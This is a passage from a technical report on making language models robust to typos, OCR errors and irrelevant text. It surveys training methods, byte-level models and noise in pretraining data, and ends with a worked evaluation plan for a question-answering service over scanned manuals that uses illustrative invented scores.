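| Supervised fine-tuning | 41.3 | 26.0 | 34.7 |
| Reward for the answer only | 42.6 | 35.2 | 39.7 |
| Reward for the answer plus RARE | 45.2 | 38.9 | 42.4 |

Most of the gain with documents came from reinforcement learning itself, and RARE added about 2.7 points. With chat histories, the answer-only reward lowered the score, while RARE raised it by 1.7 points.

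The evidence for the other two models is less clear. The largest reported gain for Qwen3-4B, from 35.7 to 55.5 with random documents, doesn't match the eleven scores beside it, which have a harmonic mean of 44.7. Before training, Qwen3-4B also solved only 14.4% of the AIME 2025 mathematics competition problems when look-alikes were present. In the benchmark's main results, the model that the paper says it used as the starting point for training solved 59.3%. If the test settings differed, part of the gain may come from a weak starting point. For Qwen3-30B, the look-alike score rose only from 50.3 to 52.7.

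Training with RARE requires a reference passage for every question and a judge model that runs throughout. For the smaller models, the judge alone occupied four GPUs. The paper states that accuracy also improves on inputs without noise, but the main training results cover only noisy conditions. All the added text was readable, so the results don't show whether RARE helps with typos or word salad.

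Masking a few attention heads also reduces the effect of irrelevant text and needs no retraining, but it does require the model's weights.

### Training on damaged text

Training on misspelled examples paired with the correct answers is a more direct remedy for typos. Tao and colleagues used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge whether film reviews are positive, changing about 0.5% of its parameters. Accuracy rose by 5%, 6% and 19% at noise rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and accuracy on clean text didn't change. On sorting news by topic, Qwen2.5-1.5B improved by 13% at the 30% noise rate, and its accuracy on clean text went from 67% to 68%.

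Both tasks need only a label, so the gains may not carry over to open-ended questions. The training also has to match the expected noise. An embedding model trained on wrong characters kept 59% of its performance when 10% of characters were replaced, compared with 52% without that training, but the training didn't help with missing words. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise protected against both.

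Sperduti tried a more radical method. Before training, a program put the inner letters of every word in alphabetical order, so "embedding" became "ebddeimng". Shuffling a word's inner letters doesn't change the sorted result, so it can't affect the model if the program sorts the user's text too. Little meaning is lost, because only 0.12% of the distinct words in a large collection of British English become identical to another word.

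A small BERT trained on sorted text scored 0.675 on a set of language tasks, compared with 0.712 for one trained on normal text. With four times as many training steps, the sorted-text model reached 0.709. The normal-text model didn't get the extra steps, so the true gap may be larger. Sorting doesn't protect against missing or wrong letters, and the sorting program has to skip numbers. Sperduti didn't test sorting on large language models.

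Random noise in pretraining data has a small effect. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, mixed random tokens into the training text of GPT-2 models. The models' loss, their average error in predicting the next token, rose by 0.2% when noise made up 5% of the data and by about 1% when it made up 20%. Average accuracy on four text-classification tasks was 71.2% with clean data and 71.3% with 20% noise.

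Random tokens concentrated on a narrow part of the vocabulary did more harm than evenly spread noise. They raised training loss less, but accuracy in one version of the test fell to 69.8%, so training loss is not a safe guide to accuracy.

Ru and colleagues also propose a remedy for models whose weights the builder can't change. It trains only a small classifier on the model's output vectors, adds noise to those vectors, and penalises differences between the gradients for the noisy and original versions. In the same version of the test, it raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points. All these tests used clean text, so they show that a model can tolerate noise in its training data, but they don't show that training with such noise helps it read garbled prompts.

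### Models that read bytes or characters

Typos should disturb a byte-level model less than a subword model, because changing one letter leaves most of its input tokens the same. Most tests support this, but the size of the advantage depends on the kind of noise.

Several tests of byte-level models use HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible of four endings for a text. The tests add noise to the text through extra spaces, missing letters, repeated letters, random capitals or all capitals. In *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024), the byte-level model scored 8 points higher on average than a token-based model trained on the same data. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) compared models matched in both training data and computation. One token-based model fell from 54.5% on clean text to an average of 30.9% with noise, not far above the 25% expected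 from guessing. All the byte-level models were more robust, although none had trained on noisy text. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) also found its byte-level models more robust than a token-based Llama 3.2.

Only the missing letters in this set look much like ordinary typos. Changes to capitals and spacing severely disrupt tokens, but people can still read the text easily. In *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025), a model that combines bytes and words also lost less accuracy than a token-based model when 10% of the characters in each word changed. But the paper highlights text in capitals, where the token-based model lost three times as much accuracy as the other model. These results probably overstate how much a byte-level model helps with everyday typing errors.

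Results with more realistic noise are mixed. Altıntaş and colleagues tested typos, scanning errors and missing spaces on fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers. The model with ByT5's tokenizer lost 14% of its clean accuracy in English and 18% in the other languages, compared with averages of 15% and 21% across all fourteen. It did better on English spelling and grammar mistakes, losing 4% against an average of 11%. The model with TokenMonster's tokenizer, which uses ordinary multi-letter tokens, lost only 10% to noise in English. The ByT5 model was at a disadvantage, though, because every model trained on the same number of tokens. Its tokens are single bytes, so it trained on about a fifth as much text as the model with Gemma-2's tokenizer.

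In *KOMBO* (2026), the performance of Korean models that read characters or parts of characters declined gradually as the typo rate rose to 40%, while models with larger tokens were highly vulnerable to typos. Tao and colleagues gave a character-level embedding model and three ordinary ones the same additional training. With 10% of characters replaced, the character-level model kept 70% of its performance, while the others kept 53% on average.

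The main drawback of byte-level models is that they are slower, because the same text becomes many more tokens. Edman and Fraser (2026) found in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* that token-based models produced output 2.8 to 3.6 times as fast as purely byte-level ones of similar size. Recent designs save time by grouping bytes into word-like units, but they lose some of the benefit of working with bytes. On tasks such as inserting a letter into a word, the purely byte-level model scored 76.6%, the grouped design most like the Byte Latent Transformer scored 54.9%, and the token-based model scored 39.7%. These tasks test whether a model can edit letters, not whether it can cope with typos.

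Converting an existing token-trained model into a byte-level one avoids training a new model from scratch. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) does this in two stages. After the first stage, the byte-level copy of Llama-3.2-3B handled several kinds of noise better than the original, but its robustness fell in the second. For most builders, it makes more sense to use a small byte-level model to restore damaged text before it reaches the main model than to replace the main model with a byte-level one.

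### A worked choice for scanned manuals

Suppose a company runs a question-answering service over scanned repair manuals. Technicians type the questions, and a commercial model that accepts only text writes the answers. The company therefore can't retrain the model or restrict its decoding, and most of the damaged text is in the manuals.

The builder first needs to know where accuracy is lost. People write 1,000 questions from the page images and correct the transcripts of the pages that contain the answers. The model then answers under four conditions. The scores are invented:

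| Pages the model receives | Corrected text | OCR text |
|---|---|---|
| The right page | 90% | 84% |
| Pages found by the search | 78% | 66% |

OCR errors lower scores by 6 points when the model is given the right page and by 12 points in the whole system, so about half of the damage seems to occur during the search. Even with corrected text, scores are another 12 points lower when the system has to search for the page than when the model is given the right one, and a spelling corrector can't recover those points.

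The builder starts with the OCR program because its mistakes affect both the search and the answer. They run two or three programs on the same pages and pick the one that gives the whole system the highest accuracy, even if another makes fewer character errors. They then add a corrector that leaves part numbers, measurements and names unchanged. The search can use both the original and the corrected text, so that one bad correction doesn't keep a page from being found. The builder can also use the prompt to explain that the text comes from a scan and tell the model to point out an unreadable number instead of guessing it. They make one change at a time and repeat the four measurements after each.

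Running the corrector on the hand-corrected pages is a quick way to check whether the repairs harm clean text. The corrector should change nothing on those pages, so every change is a mistake that someone can read and add to the list of exceptions.

The other check compares answers to the same clean questions before and after the change. The builder sets the largest acceptable loss in advance, for example 2 points. Suppose 24 of 1,000 answers go from right to wrong and 20 go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 0.4 points, and the standard error is about √(24 + 20) / 1,000, or 0.7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 0.9, so the change passes. With 200 questions, 5 new errors and 4 new correct answers, the interval would run from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 2.4, which is too wide to tell whether the loss is acceptable.

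Some answers will change between runs even if the text doesn't, so the builder should also run the old system twice and count the answers that differ. Someone should then read every answer that went from right to wrong. If several of them contain a changed torque setting or part number, the corrector needs another exception, even though the average loss is within the limit.
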